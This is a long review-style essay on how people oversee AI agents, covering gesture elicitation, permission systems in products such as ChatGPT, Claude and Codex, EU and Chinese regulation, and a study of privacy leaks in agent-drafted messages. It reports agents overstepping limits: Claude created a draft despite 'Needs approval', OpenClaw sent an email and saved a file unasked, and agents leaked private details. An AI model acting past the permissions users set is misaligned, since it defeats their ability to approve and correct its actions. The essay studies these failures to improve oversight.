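An elicitation study shows people an effect and asks them for a command that would cause it. A researcher might show a photograph growing larger on a screen and ask what the person would do to make that happen. Researchers then group similar answers and usually adopt the most popular one for each effect. Leusmann, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction*, cite reviews that counted more than 267 such studies. On average, a study collected 723 gestures from 25 people for 16 effects.

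In *Eliciting Gestures for Novel Note-taking Interactions*, Gero, Chilton and colleagues (2021) asked 21 tablet owners to imagine an app that could read their handwriting, and to show what gesture they would use for each of eight actions. The researchers measured agreement on each action by squaring the share of people who made each kind of gesture and adding up the squares. If six out of ten people draw a line through a word to delete it, three circle it and one shakes the tablet, agreement is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. This is the chance that two answers picked at random will match, if the same answer can be picked twice. The score depends heavily on how researchers group the answers. Agreement on how to copy text was 0.36 when the researchers counted every kind of tap as one gesture, but 0.165 when they separated long presses, double taps and triple taps.

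When the researchers asked how to hide a list of bullet points, many people first said there must be an icon to tap. If someone suggested only menus or a keyboard, the researcher asked for something else, and some people could not think of anything even when given time. Others were more inventive. Some wrote a question mark or a "g" for Google next to a phrase to search the web for it. Legacy bias is therefore strong, but plenty of people sometimes avoid it.

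In *Iterative Design of Gestures During Elicitation*, Danielescu and Piorkowski (2021) describe an earlier study in which people said they would pretend their hand was a mouse. Danielescu and Piorkowski suggest that people fall back on old habits because inventing something takes mental effort.

### Asking for a second and third idea

In 2014, Morris and colleagues proposed three remedies for legacy bias. The first, priming, gives people an experience beforehand that may loosen their habits. The idea came from a finding that people who had just handled physical objects were less likely to rely only on pointing when they used a touch table. The second, production, asks each person for several proposals instead of one. The third has people work with partners.

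Later studies disagree about how well these techniques work. Danielescu and Piorkowski report that priming has had mixed results. Some studies of production found more novel gestures, and others found little change. One found an improvement mainly for the actions that had attracted the most familiar proposals.

Danielescu and Piorkowski asked 22 people to propose body gestures for controlling a large public display. Participants could propose as many gestures as they liked for each action, and they averaged five. Among the ten participants the researchers analysed in detail, 30% of favourite gestures were the person's first idea for that action, and 34% came after the third.

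The researchers conclude that some people need to experiment before they find a gesture they like. But if people picked a favourite at random from five gestures, they would choose the first 20% of the time and the fourth or fifth 40% of the time. The later ideas did no better than that, and the first ideas did slightly better. Still, the limit of three proposals that many studies impose would have excluded a third of the favourites.

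People still suggested familiar gestures alongside the extra ones. All ten suggested a swipe to turn the page, and eight suggested a pinch to zoom out, as on a phone. About 10% of all the gestures were refinements of an earlier one, most often with the palm turned another way or the hand in a different shape. If Joan were asked for three ways to halt her agent, she might well suggest a stop button, a larger stop button and saying "stop" aloud.

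### Is a familiar proposal a bad one?

Familiar proposals may have advantages. People who share a metaphor are more likely to agree on a gesture, and there is evidence that people learn gestures based on metaphors faster. Köpsel and Bubalo, whom Danielescu and Piorkowski cite, argue that legacy bias, the tendency to propose gestures from older devices, can help introduce the public gently to new ways of interacting. But when Cafaro and colleagues had people imagine a scenario before proposing gestures, fewer of the gestures came from older devices, and people found the resulting gestures easier to discover.

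The case for familiar agent controls is strongest in an emergency. If Joan sees her agent about to pay for the wrong flight, a stop button she recognises is more useful than a cleverer control she has to look for. But an elicitation study shows only whether people would think of a control, not whether it prevents harm. Leusmann and colleagues recommend checking proposals with a second group. In their study, 16 people devised movements for a robot arm to express things such as curiosity, and 260 others watched videos and said what they thought the arm was expressing. A similar check for agents could show people a stop button and ask what would happen to a half-sent email if they pressed it.

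A deeper problem with using elicitation to design oversight is that the researcher supplies the effect, and the participant only has to find a way to cause it. Everyone understands zooming in, and almost any gesture would do. With an agent, the hard part is often thinking of the effect. Joan might be safest if her agent could read only the emails about Lisbon, and only until the trip is booked. She could probably suggest a button or a menu for that limit if a researcher described it to her, but she might never think of the limit if the researcher just asked what controls she wanted.

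### When the same instruction gives different results

A touch table usually responds to a gesture the same way each time, but generative AI may not. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) looked back at four of their own laboratory studies, two on in-car voice assistants and two on image tools for designers. They concluded that unpredictable output makes people rely even more on familiar ways of interacting.

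People learn a new control by trying it and seeing what happens. If a designer scribbles on a picture to show where a tree should go, and the tool adds the tree the first time but produces an irrelevant image the second time, the designer can't tell whether the scribble was poor or the model misread it. Typing a request feels safer, and some of the designers preferred it to sketching. When people in one of the car studies were unsure what to do, they used the kind of commands they would give a home assistant.

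The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers were reflecting on their own studies and did not compare each system with a predictable version. One of the image studies used a paper prototype, partly to avoid unpredictable output, and some designers preferred typing there too. They cited their training and their confidence with text, so habit alone may explain the preference. In the other image study, typed requests gave more consistent results than scribbles, which is a good reason to type. None of the four studies asked people to oversee an agent.

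Park and colleagues also noticed that the way a product was introduced seemed to affect which inputs people used. In one image study, people practised typing, scribbling and annotating in a warm-up task, and later used a wider range of inputs. In one of the car studies, the introduction demonstrated a generic voice command, and people mostly stuck to commands. The studies used different products, so comparing them can only suggest what to test. If the same holds for agents, a tutorial that shows a new user how to press Allow may teach her little about the other controls.

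### Handing over the work

The studies discussed so far asked people how they would operate something. A few recent studies have asked people what they want from agents, and the answers depend a good deal on whether people had to think of a control themselves or could choose from a list.

In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) first interviewed 12 Americans who worried about how their information spread between apps. They did not ask about agents, because few people had used one and the question might have narrowed the discussion. Some interviewees proposed controls anyway. One wanted companies to delete personal data after a set time, another wanted to use a pseudonym on Uber, and a third wanted to be able to block a person completely on every social network. Most of these are stronger versions of controls that already exist somewhere.

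The researchers then invented nine agents that might help with the problems the interviewees had described. They drew a short storyboard for each agent, and 116 people each ranked three of the storyboards. The table groups the agents by how much they would do without the user and gives each one's overall rank in brackets.

| Who acts | Proposed agents |
|---|---|
| The agent, without supervision | Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent (2), History Sweeper (3), Post Central Manager (4) |
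| The agent, with the user confirming key decisions | Digital Identity Manager (1), Auto Redactor (8), Simulated Privacy Community (9) |
| The user, with advice from the agent | Summary Bot (5), Contextual Strategy Bot (6), App Dictionary (7) |

All three agents that would act alone ranked above all three that would only advise. Xu and Li argue that this challenges the assumption that users want control. Their respondents' comments support this argument, and one respondent called manual deletion "extremely tiresome".

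But autonomy cannot fully explain the ranking, because the agents that would ask for confirmation came first, eighth and last. Each agent also dealt with a different problem, so people may have ranked the problems as much as the solutions. The top-ranked agent, the Digital Identity Manager, finds what is publicly visible about a person and suggests how to become more anonymous, which sounds closer to advice than its place in the table implies.

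The storyboards also ended with the problem solved, so nobody saw the History Sweeper delete something its owner needed. A few people did worry about what would happen if someone hacked an agent with access to everything. The History Sweeper follows a standing rule, deleting at intervals the user sets. People who like it may be glad to stop deleting things by hand while still wanting to decide what gets deleted and when. The rankings are good evidence that people do not want to tidy up years of posts by hand, but weaker evidence that they would give up the power to stop an agent.

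### What people mention without being prompted

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking for proposals. The researchers surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, money and mental health. Anyone who wanted AI to do at least a little of a task then described in their own words how it should do it. One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers into eight overlapping categories.

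In two thirds of the answers, people asked the AI to help, suggest or work alongside them, and in 48.0% they asked it to do the task or produce the result itself. They explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or override in only 8.8% of answers (about 190), and asked for sources, reasons or confirmation that an action had taken place in 3.3%. One person wanted an appointment-booking agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", and another wanted proof that an agent had cancelled a subscription.

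Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while they keep some involvement or the final say. The 8.8% seems low for that, but the question was about how the AI should do the task, and people may not have thought to mention supervision. Someone who asks for suggestions probably assumes the decision is still theirs. When asked about human involvement, people supported it. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in a team of a human and an AI at 3.43, compared with 3.02 for an AI agent alone, and the need for collaboration at 3.24.

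So people who do not ask for a control might still accept it, but many probably would not look for it. If Joan's agent had a page for limiting which emails it could read, she might approve of the idea in a survey and still never open the page.

People who already use agents have had more reason to think about controls. *PrivWeb* interviewed 15 experienced users in China, 14 of them men, about how they protected their privacy. Their methods included private browsing windows, lists of permitted applications, sandboxes and separate networks. One cleared the browsing history and session data so that an agent would find little to read. Another replaced the names of people and organisations in work documents with codes, then restored the names afterwards.

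These habits come from ordinary browsing and computer security, and the interviewees suggested them without being shown a list of options. Several are quite good. A private window normally opens without the user's signed-in accounts, so an agent working in it has less to misuse, and a sandbox limits the damage even when the user is not paying attention. But a private window does not stop an agent from sending its maker a screenshot of the page, which was one of the interviewees' main worries.

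The interviewees also wanted control at critical moments, such as payments or the capture of screenshots, without having to supervise every step. Some wanted notices before the agent started, some wanted them afterwards, and several did not want interruptions in between. These requests are less spontaneous than the habits, because the researchers asked when notices should appear. They had built their questions around "notice and consent", the traditional approach in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and asks them to agree.

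### Trials that come close to testing familiarity

Surveys and interviews cannot show whether familiarity makes people better or worse at using a control. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Active Online Choices* comes closest to testing this. It consisted of three randomised trials for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, each with about 2,000 participants. Participants read about the preferences of a fictional person called Alex, then adjusted mock settings for a phone, a web browser or a social network to match them, so the researchers knew which settings were right.

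In the phone trial, one group saw a simplified version of ordinary phone settings. Three other groups saw a slider, a "private mode" button, or a choice of organisations that could pick the settings for them. The researchers expected about half of users to know private mode from their browsers. The private mode button raised accuracy by around 14 percentage points over the ordinary settings, but the slider raised accuracy by 21.

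Private mode did not significantly help people whose version of Alex was the most concerned about privacy. This Alex also wanted fewer notifications, which the "Private" button did not change, and many people pressed it and submitted their answer with the notification setting wrong. People who knew private mode from a browser had no particular reason to expect it to affect notifications, so the familiar name may not have caused the mistake. A single button that seemed to take care of everything could have caused it under any name.

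The third design let people hand the choice to a technology company, a mental health charity or a consumer organisation, and they tended to choose the technology company. Its settings suited a relaxed Alex well, but people with the most concerned Alex did worse than those who had the ordinary settings. The Behavioural Insights Team thought the design's results were due to how familiar the organisation was and how closely people associated it with the digital world. This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers let participants pick the organisation instead of randomly assigning them a well-known or obscure one, so they could not separate familiarity from a belief that technology companies understand phones.

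In the social media trial, a slider, a private mode and a set of toggles all made people feel more in control, raising the average rating from 2.1 to as much as 2.4 on a scale that ran up to 4. None of them significantly improved accuracy. More people did very well than with the ordinary settings, but more also did very badly, perhaps because one click could now change several settings at once. In the private mode version, a single button changed three of the four settings that mattered. A maker that tested its agent's controls only by asking users how they felt could choose a design that does not help users on average.

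None of these trials varied familiarity alone. The slider and private mode differed in layout and in how they grouped the settings, as well as in how well people knew them. Unlike the new designs, the ordinary settings came with some options already selected. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to familiar and unfamiliar versions of an agent's controls.

A prompt that looks like a licence agreement and one in an unfamiliar format differ in design as well as familiarity, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of familiarity. Researchers could instead have half the participants practise with a new control for a week on harmless tasks, then compare how well the two halves tell unauthorized actions from safe ones. Because both groups would use the same control, its design could not explain a difference between them.

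## Consumer agents and the people using them for the first time

To see how agents let people set permissions, Michael and Roesner compared five commercial products with 21 permission systems for agents, nearly all from research papers. Four of the five products give users a short phone-style menu, with choices such as "Always allow" and "Blocked". The research systems vary much more. Some accept rules in plain English, and one lets users write rules as programs.

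### Following one rule through an agent

Michael and Roesner divide the work of a permission system into three stages. Suppose Joan never wants her agent to send anyone her passport number. She specifies that rule, the system derives an internal version of it, and a mechanism enforces that version while the agent works. Errors can occur at any stage.

In six of the 21 systems, Joan would type the sentence. In others she would pick "Never" from a menu or fill in a template, such as "if an outgoing message contains this number, block it". Three systems attach labels to information, and software then stops anything private from flowing to a public destination. This would suit a passport number well, but users of these systems can often label only their own request. If the agent found the number in an old email, Joan might have no way to mark it as private. Five systems don't let her state a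 rule and instead use her request and other context to predict what she would allow.

A system can use a menu choice directly as its internal rule, but if Joan typed a sentence, a model usually has to translate it, and she may never see the translation. The model might turn "never send my passport number" into "block any message containing these nine characters", which would let a photograph of the passport through. A system that predicts rules might instead infer from Joan's request to book a flight that the airline is allowed to have the number, which is a sensible guess but the opposite of what she wanted.

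The weakest way to enforce a rule is to tell the agent about it and rely on the agent to comply. An automated reviewer can check each message before it goes out, but it may judge the same message differently on another day, and an attacker can write text to fool it. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, but it won't check photographs if the rule doesn't cover them. The system can also ask Joan about each message, but then she has to enforce the rule herself by spotting the number.

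Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the research systems: little work for the user, a formally precise rule, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. Each quality appeared in 11 or 12 of the 21 systems, but no system had all three, which they find surprising because some systems combine two. The effort of writing a precise rule may be one reason. A model can save Joan that effort, but then somebody has to check that the model understood her.

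Only six of the research systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two update their rules whenever the user allows or denies something, and the user can't prevent or reverse the update. If Joan once let a hotel have her passport number, such a system might treat that as her rule for all hotels. This is risky because phone users' first answers were often a poor guide to their later ones.

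### Five products in mid-2026

Commercial agents mostly do better on changing permissions. To test their controls, Michael and Roesner set up each product with a new account, granted it a little access and gave it tasks under every available setting. They then withdrew the access and repeated the tasks. The products were ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, and Codex, an OpenAI agent that also runs on the desktop.

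| Product | What the user could set | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Permissions for connected services | It asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | It opened Gmail there without asking |
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | It sometimes created an email draft without asking, despite "Needs approval" |
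| Claude Cowork | Access to folders | Users could not withdraw access within the app, and old sessions kept it |
| Codex | Prompts or an automated reviewer | The reviewer was off by default, and users could not turn it on for some tools only |

Menus like these don't let Joan set her rule. She can block the agent from sending email, let it send any email, or check each message for the number herself before approving it.

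Michael and Roesner conclude that the products push users towards one of two extremes, either answering a stream of prompts or handing the decisions to a model whose reasoning they can barely see or influence. At least one coding agent has since made automated review the default.

The Claude case shows how the two can be confused. The researchers set creating drafts to "Needs approval" and asked Claude to write an email. Claude created the draft without an approval prompt, and a log in the browser recorded that the action needed no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

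An unsent draft does little harm, and the inference was reasonable, since they had asked for an email. But if a user such as Joan has chosen "Needs approval" and sees no prompt, she will assume that nothing requiring her approval has happened. She also can't turn off this kind of review without blocking the action altogether.

Claude Cowork's permissions could mislead people in a similar way. A new session started without the old permissions, so a user might think they had expired. But if she reopened last week's session from the app's history, the agent could still read or delete files in the folder. The researchers found no way to end that access permanently except by uninstalling the app or revoking access through the operating system, where possible. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents in which Zhang and Wang also found missing or deceptive options for withdrawing permission.

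These findings describe the products in May, June and July 2026. The companies often change these products and do not publish how they work inside, so individual settings may be different by now. Adding a place for Joan's rule is probably harder than adding a missing button, because a menu that covered both sending messages and their contents would be much longer.

### Thirty-one beginners

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* examined what happens when people use a consumer agent for the first time. Its title alludes to *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999), in which twelve experienced email users had 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP 5.0, which had an attractive interface. Only a third succeeded, and a quarter accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted.

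The 31 participants in the agent study had never used an agent, though 20 of them used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each thought aloud while doing two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each task. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants used Operator, an OpenAI agent with its own browser, or Manus, a general-purpose agent that displays its computer screen beside the chat. Most completed their tasks reasonably well and were impressed, but the researchers identified five barriers.

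People often misunderstood what the agents could do and what the agents needed users to do. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to press "Take Over" so they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand back control. One woman thought she was supposed to make the slides herself. "You're throwing the job back at me," she said. Taking over the browser is one of the few ways a person can intervene during a task, and she misunderstood the request even though nothing had malfunctioned.

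People also had to trust the agents before the agents had shown they were competent or secure. One man did not want to give an agent his Google account details. Another became less willing to rely on an agent after noticing that it had planned his trip without asking whether he wanted a room with one bed or two.

A third barrier was that the agents did not adapt to different ways of working together. Some people wanted to shape every slide, while others wanted only the finished deck. One participant wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button. Manus accepted new instructions while it was working, but some people missed the message inviting them to give any. Others hesitated because they thought the agent might lose its progress.

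Following the agents' work was tiring. Manus produced a detailed log with entries such as "scrolling down" and "clicking element", and one participant couldn't tell whether something had gone wrong or this was just jargon. Several people ignored the logs and judged only the result. Others wanted to follow along, but the important steps went by too quickly in paragraphs that all looked the same.

Finally, the agents were bad at detecting and reporting their own limits. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites that it could not control, and often froze without an error message. Fourteen of the 31 people ran into at least one operational error. Many did not realise that Operator had failed, and blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. The interviewer eventually had to step in.

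These people nevertheless rated the agents highly. On a standard usability questionnaire, which measures how easy and pleasant a product is to use, average scores ranged from 69.2 out of 100 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. Whitten and Tygar had argued that security software must meet a different standard, part of which is that people "don't make dangerous errors". A product can score well on the questionnaire, or look good as PGP 5.0 did, and still fail that standard.

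The study cannot show how often beginners would catch a dangerous error by an agent, because the researchers planted no such errors and chose tasks they knew the agents could do. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT's agent. Better models may freeze less often, but they will not necessarily help someone who misunderstands a button. OpenAI could have reduced that confusion by labelling the button "Sign in to Google Slides, then return control".

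The requests for pause and stop buttons are sensible, and they fit the evidence on legacy bias, since people know both buttons from other machines. But a stop button would not have helped the people who failed to notice that Operator was stuck.

### What the students regretted

The 31 beginners mostly struggled to get work done. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) looked more directly at what people want an agent to ask about. They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and was later involved in a widely discussed incident with a user's inbox. All the students had used ChatGPT. Twelve had used tools that act for the user, mostly just a few times, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable.

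Each student gave the agent five tasks, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated it from 1 to 5 after each one. The table gives the average ratings.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
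| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students' trust in the agent varied by task. They were fairly relaxed about four of the tasks but wanted to approve the email. The email differed significantly (in the statistical sense) from every other task in how much they wanted to give approval, and from every task except the schedule in how much they trusted the agent.

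Pochampally and colleagues expected the assignment check to have the highest stakes, because a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong file. But the students wanted approval for it least. The researchers suggest that people worry less about the stakes than about actions they can't undo and that other people will see. If so, Joan might let her agent recommend a €900 flight but want to read a two-line email to her landlord before the agent sends it.

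The comparison is not quite fair, because the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. If it had submitted the assignment itself, students might well have wanted it to ask first. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways. Every student also did the email task second, so some of the alarm may have come from seeing the agent act on the outside world for the first time.

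### Errors or exceeded authority?

After the email task, all 20 students commented that OpenClaw had sent the message without checking with them, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret over what an agent did without authorization rather than over the quality of its work.

Those numbers are weaker evidence for separating the two than they appear. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the unease may have been about quality. The researchers inferred regret mainly from answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of the task, and did not ask students to rate it. That question prompted students to name a risk whether or not they regretted anything.

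Sending the email was also probably not overreach, since the task was to have the agent write and send it. One student admitted asking for this but still thought OpenClaw should have waited, because they might have wanted to add or remove something. The request seemed complete until the student saw the result, as happened to the spreadsheet users in the study by Kumar and colleagues. A person can authorize an action and still want to see the specific version before it becomes final.

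The schedule task is better evidence that people object when an agent exceeds its authority. OpenClaw saved an unrequested file in the students' folder, and 8 of the 20 students commented on it with surprise, although the schedule was useful. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file. The harm was trivial, so the complaint is harder to attribute to a bad result. The agent exceeding its authority probably explains much of the students' discomfort, but the study does not rule out that errors contributed.

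When the researchers asked about safeguards, 15 students wanted better previews before actions and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. Both are familiar from email programs and phones. OpenClaw gave the students neither, so the study shows that they would welcome a prompt, but not whether they would still read it after the first week.

Pochampally and colleagues propose permissions like those on a phone. The agent would always ask before sending email, never ask before searching files, and ask once before writing files and remember the answer. Setting permissions by type of action fits how the students' trust varied. But remembering one answer about writing files would bring back the weakness of phone permissions, since saving a new schedule and overwriting the only copy of a contract both write a file.

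The researchers also suggest a running log of every file the agent touches, which would have shown the extra schedule file without another prompt. They note that people may ignore a log that is too detailed, as several of the beginners did with Manus.

### Requiring controls by law

At present, an agent's maker largely decides whether users get previews, logs or a way to withdraw permission. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should require some of these controls. Laws already regulate other interfaces. Several countries require marketing emails to include a one-click way to unsubscribe, and European privacy law requires websites to offer choices about consent.

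They mainly argue that a control depends on the system behind it. If the law requires a working stop button, the maker has to build an agent that can stop cleanly, and must also decide what happens to a half-complete payment. A rule about the interface therefore also governs how the system is built, and an inspector can begin checking the system from the outside.

Feng and colleagues examined 22 agentic systems and chose six features that regulators could require:

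- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- ways for the user to interrupt the agent or take over
- a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise the agent on sensitive pages, such as a bank's website, while it collects less information
- rules that the user can write, including rules about when the agent must ask
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit
- a display that shows whether the agent is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still secure

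Some of these features make products easier to use, so makers already have commercial reasons to offer them. Feng and colleagues would begin with the features that makers have least reason to add on their own. For instance, many products show the agent's reasoning, but few report on the condition of the sandbox. By the same reasoning, regulators might prioritize a reliable way to withdraw permission, although it is not one of the six features. Such a control probably does little for sales, because its absence is hard to notice until someone needs it.

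Feng and colleagues also point out how each requirement could fail. A displayed chain of reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision, and a poor measure of a sandbox's condition could make people trust a broken sandbox. Watch mode can keep a person in front of the screen without ensuring that they pay attention.

Cookie notices are a more worrying precedent than unsubscribe buttons. European law required a real choice, but most of the British websites that Nouwens and colleagues checked didn't meet that requirement, and many people clicked through the notices anyway. A law on agents could similarly lead to many approval prompts that pass inspection but catch few mistakes.

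Feng and colleagues want regulators to learn from that experience by testing how interface rules affect users. They also want government safety institutes and independent evaluators to verify that required controls behave as expected. For a permission prompt, that should include measuring the catch rate, because otherwise a maker could pass by showing that the Deny button works, even if users never press it.

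### What the law requires so far

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight, but it will rarely apply to an agent like Joan's because it covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the law firm DLA Piper, these include many systems used in areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Sorting one's own email and booking a trip are in none of those areas.

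The answer could change if the maker promoted the same agent for screening job applicants. The law firm William Fry, discussing the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid high-risk classification if the product's marketing encouraged high-risk uses. Adding an approval prompt would not avoid it either. Arthur Cox, another law firm, explains that under the draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The law requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk.

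Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not apply yet. Many of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems, but this does not make agents high-risk.

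China has addressed agents more directly. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued guidelines on them in May 2026. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, users must keep the final say over decisions and be able to see what an agent does. Sectors such as healthcare and public safety face mandatory standards and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. An agent that books trips would probably count as low-risk, so its maker would decide what having the final say means in practice.

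## Checking a message before the agent sends it

Most of the students who used OpenClaw wanted better previews. Previews do seem well suited to untrained overseers, because they show the whole message in plain language and most people have reread an email before sending it. *Can Humans Oversee Agents to Prevent Privacy Leakage?* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether 300 people would reject a message drafted by an agent when it contained private details. Only 17 of them had used an AI agent before.

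### A reply to a mother

Each participant worked through one of six scenarios. In one, the participant's mother had sent a message asking about work. Participants first wrote a reply without AI. The researchers then introduced an agent that could look things up in the user's accounts, and showed participants the reply it had drafted. After a line of thanks, the agent had written that the team was expanding into emerging markets and the technology sector, and that the user had been analysing financial projections. The draft ended by mentioning a charity run and some team-building.

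Participants chose between this draft and their own, or said both looked good, and explained why. The researchers raised privacy only afterwards, when they described the plans as the company's confidential strategy and asked how harmful it would be to reveal them. Of the participants, 54% said revealing the expansion plans would be harmful, and 64% said the same of the projections. In their own replies, participants had included an average of only 3% of the details they considered harmful to reveal.

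Across all six scenarios, 48.0% of people preferred the agent's draft or liked both. On average, people's own messages contained 15.7% of the details they later rated harmful. The messages they chose contained 38.4% or 55.0%, depending on how Zhang, Guo and Li treated the ambiguous answer "both look good". The lower figure counts only people who preferred the agent's draft outright. The higher figure also counts those who liked both, because an agent's draft normally goes out unless the user objects. The higher figure is closer to Joan's position, since she would rarely have her own reply to send instead.

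### Why people chose the message they did

Zhang, Guo and Li used a clustering algorithm to group people by their choice, their trust in the agent, the harm they saw in the details and whether they had mentioned privacy. It produced six patterns and left out four people.

| Main reason for the choice | People | Message chosen | Found something harmful when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 85 | Their own | Yes |
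| Their own voice | 38 | Their own | Yes |
| Their own voice | 22 | Their own | No |
| Usefulness of the agent's draft | 64 | The agent's, or both | Yes |
| Usefulness of the agent's draft | 58 | The agent's, or both | No |
| Varied (their own message had disclosed the same harmful details) | 29 | Varied | Yes |

Only the 85 people in the first row, 28.3% of the total, used the preview as a designer would hope. One of them was helping a friend apply for a job, and the agent's draft mentioned that a rival candidate's father was in hospital. She did not want to use his situation "to get my foot in the door".

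The 38 people in the second row avoided the disclosure too, but mostly because they thought their own message sounded more like them. Zhang, Guo and Li expect such people to become more vulnerable as agents get better at personal expression.

The 64 people in the fourth row accepted drafts containing every detail they later called harmful. More than half of them praised the amount of detail. One man in the study had left confidential details about his work out of his own message. He liked the agent's draft, which included them, because it gave "specific details about my work", then rated the confidential ones very harmful to reveal.

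These patterns also suggest that the 55.0% figure is too high. Under the study's own definition, the 80 people who found nothing harmful should count as zero. 71 of the 85 who cited privacy should too, because they chose their own messages, which contained nothing they rated harmful. Even if the other 149 people had disclosed everything, the average would be only 49.7%. The published figure may count everyone who accepted the agent's draft as disclosing something harmful, including those who saw no harm in it. If only the 64 people in the fourth row disclosed more than they had in their own messages, the average still roughly doubled, from 15.7% to between about 29% and 35%.

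A catch rate is harder to work out because every agent draft in the study contained sensitive details, so someone who always prefers their own writing would be counted as catching all of them. Of the 216 people in the table who found something harmful, at least 123 (57%) kept their own message, but only about 39% kept it and cited privacy as the reason.

### Reading for the wrong thing

Habituation cannot explain the result, because each person saw only one draft. They also read it closely enough to comment on its structure and tone. One participant noticed the work details in the reply to the mother, but worried that they might not interest her.

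It is more likely that people checked the draft the way they check their own emails. Someone who writes to her mother decides what to mention as she writes, so when she rereads the message she mostly needs to look for mistakes and awkward phrasing. When an agent writes the message, the agent chooses the facts, and she still has to decide whether her mother should know them. If she only proofreads, she skips that decision. The study did not compare proofreading with another way of checking, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits the reasons people gave.

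If this is right, a preview fails differently from a phone permission. Many Android users did not understand what they were allowing. With the preview, people could read exactly what the agent would send, and 63.7% said they wanted to review messages before they went out.

### Would people do better with their own secrets?

The participants were protecting an imaginary employer, and nobody sent anything. The study included only people who found their scenario relevant to their lives, but 42% of them called it only "somewhat relevant". Someone with a real job to lose might read more carefully. On the other hand, Joan would usually see only the agent's draft, while the participants wrote their own reply first. That probably helped them, because it made them think about the message and gave them a version to compare with the agent's.

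Participants also had to accept or reject the whole draft, whereas Joan could delete a sentence, though that would help her only if she noticed it.

The harm ratings are open to a stronger objection. The researchers asked for them after naming privacy as the issue and, in the mother's case, after calling the plans confidential. The expansion plans then averaged 4.06 on a seven-point scale, barely above the midpoint. Some people may have knowingly accepted a small risk in return for a better message, and a few said they had weighed privacy against usefulness. Leaving a detail out of a short reply also doesn't prove that someone wanted to keep it secret.

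The objection is weaker for a scenario about a trip to Paris, in which the agent drafted a Facebook post giving the user's flight, hotel and check-in time. Between 74% and 88% of people rated each of those details harmful to post.

### What newer models change

The drafts are now at least two years old, and some later models disclose less. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o shared something it should not have in 92.0% of the cases designed to test this, and GPT-5 did so in 60.2%. But capable models can still disclose often. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found that among agents that completed more than three quarters of their tasks, the share of attempted tasks with a disclosure ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

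In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer agents on 936 tasks and found disclosures in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks. They worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, so everyday rates are probably lower. In one task, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background-check record in an update to a hiring manager about a candidate.

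On average, the agents disclosed credit card information in 17.1% of cases, booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. The more frequent disclosures may also be harder for a reviewer to notice. Joan would probably spot a card number in an email to her landlord, but the dates she will be away look like the helpful detail that people praised in the older drafts. Better models should make bad drafts rarer, but these tests had no human readers, so they didn't measure whether people would catch the ones that remain.

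### Asking only about risky messages

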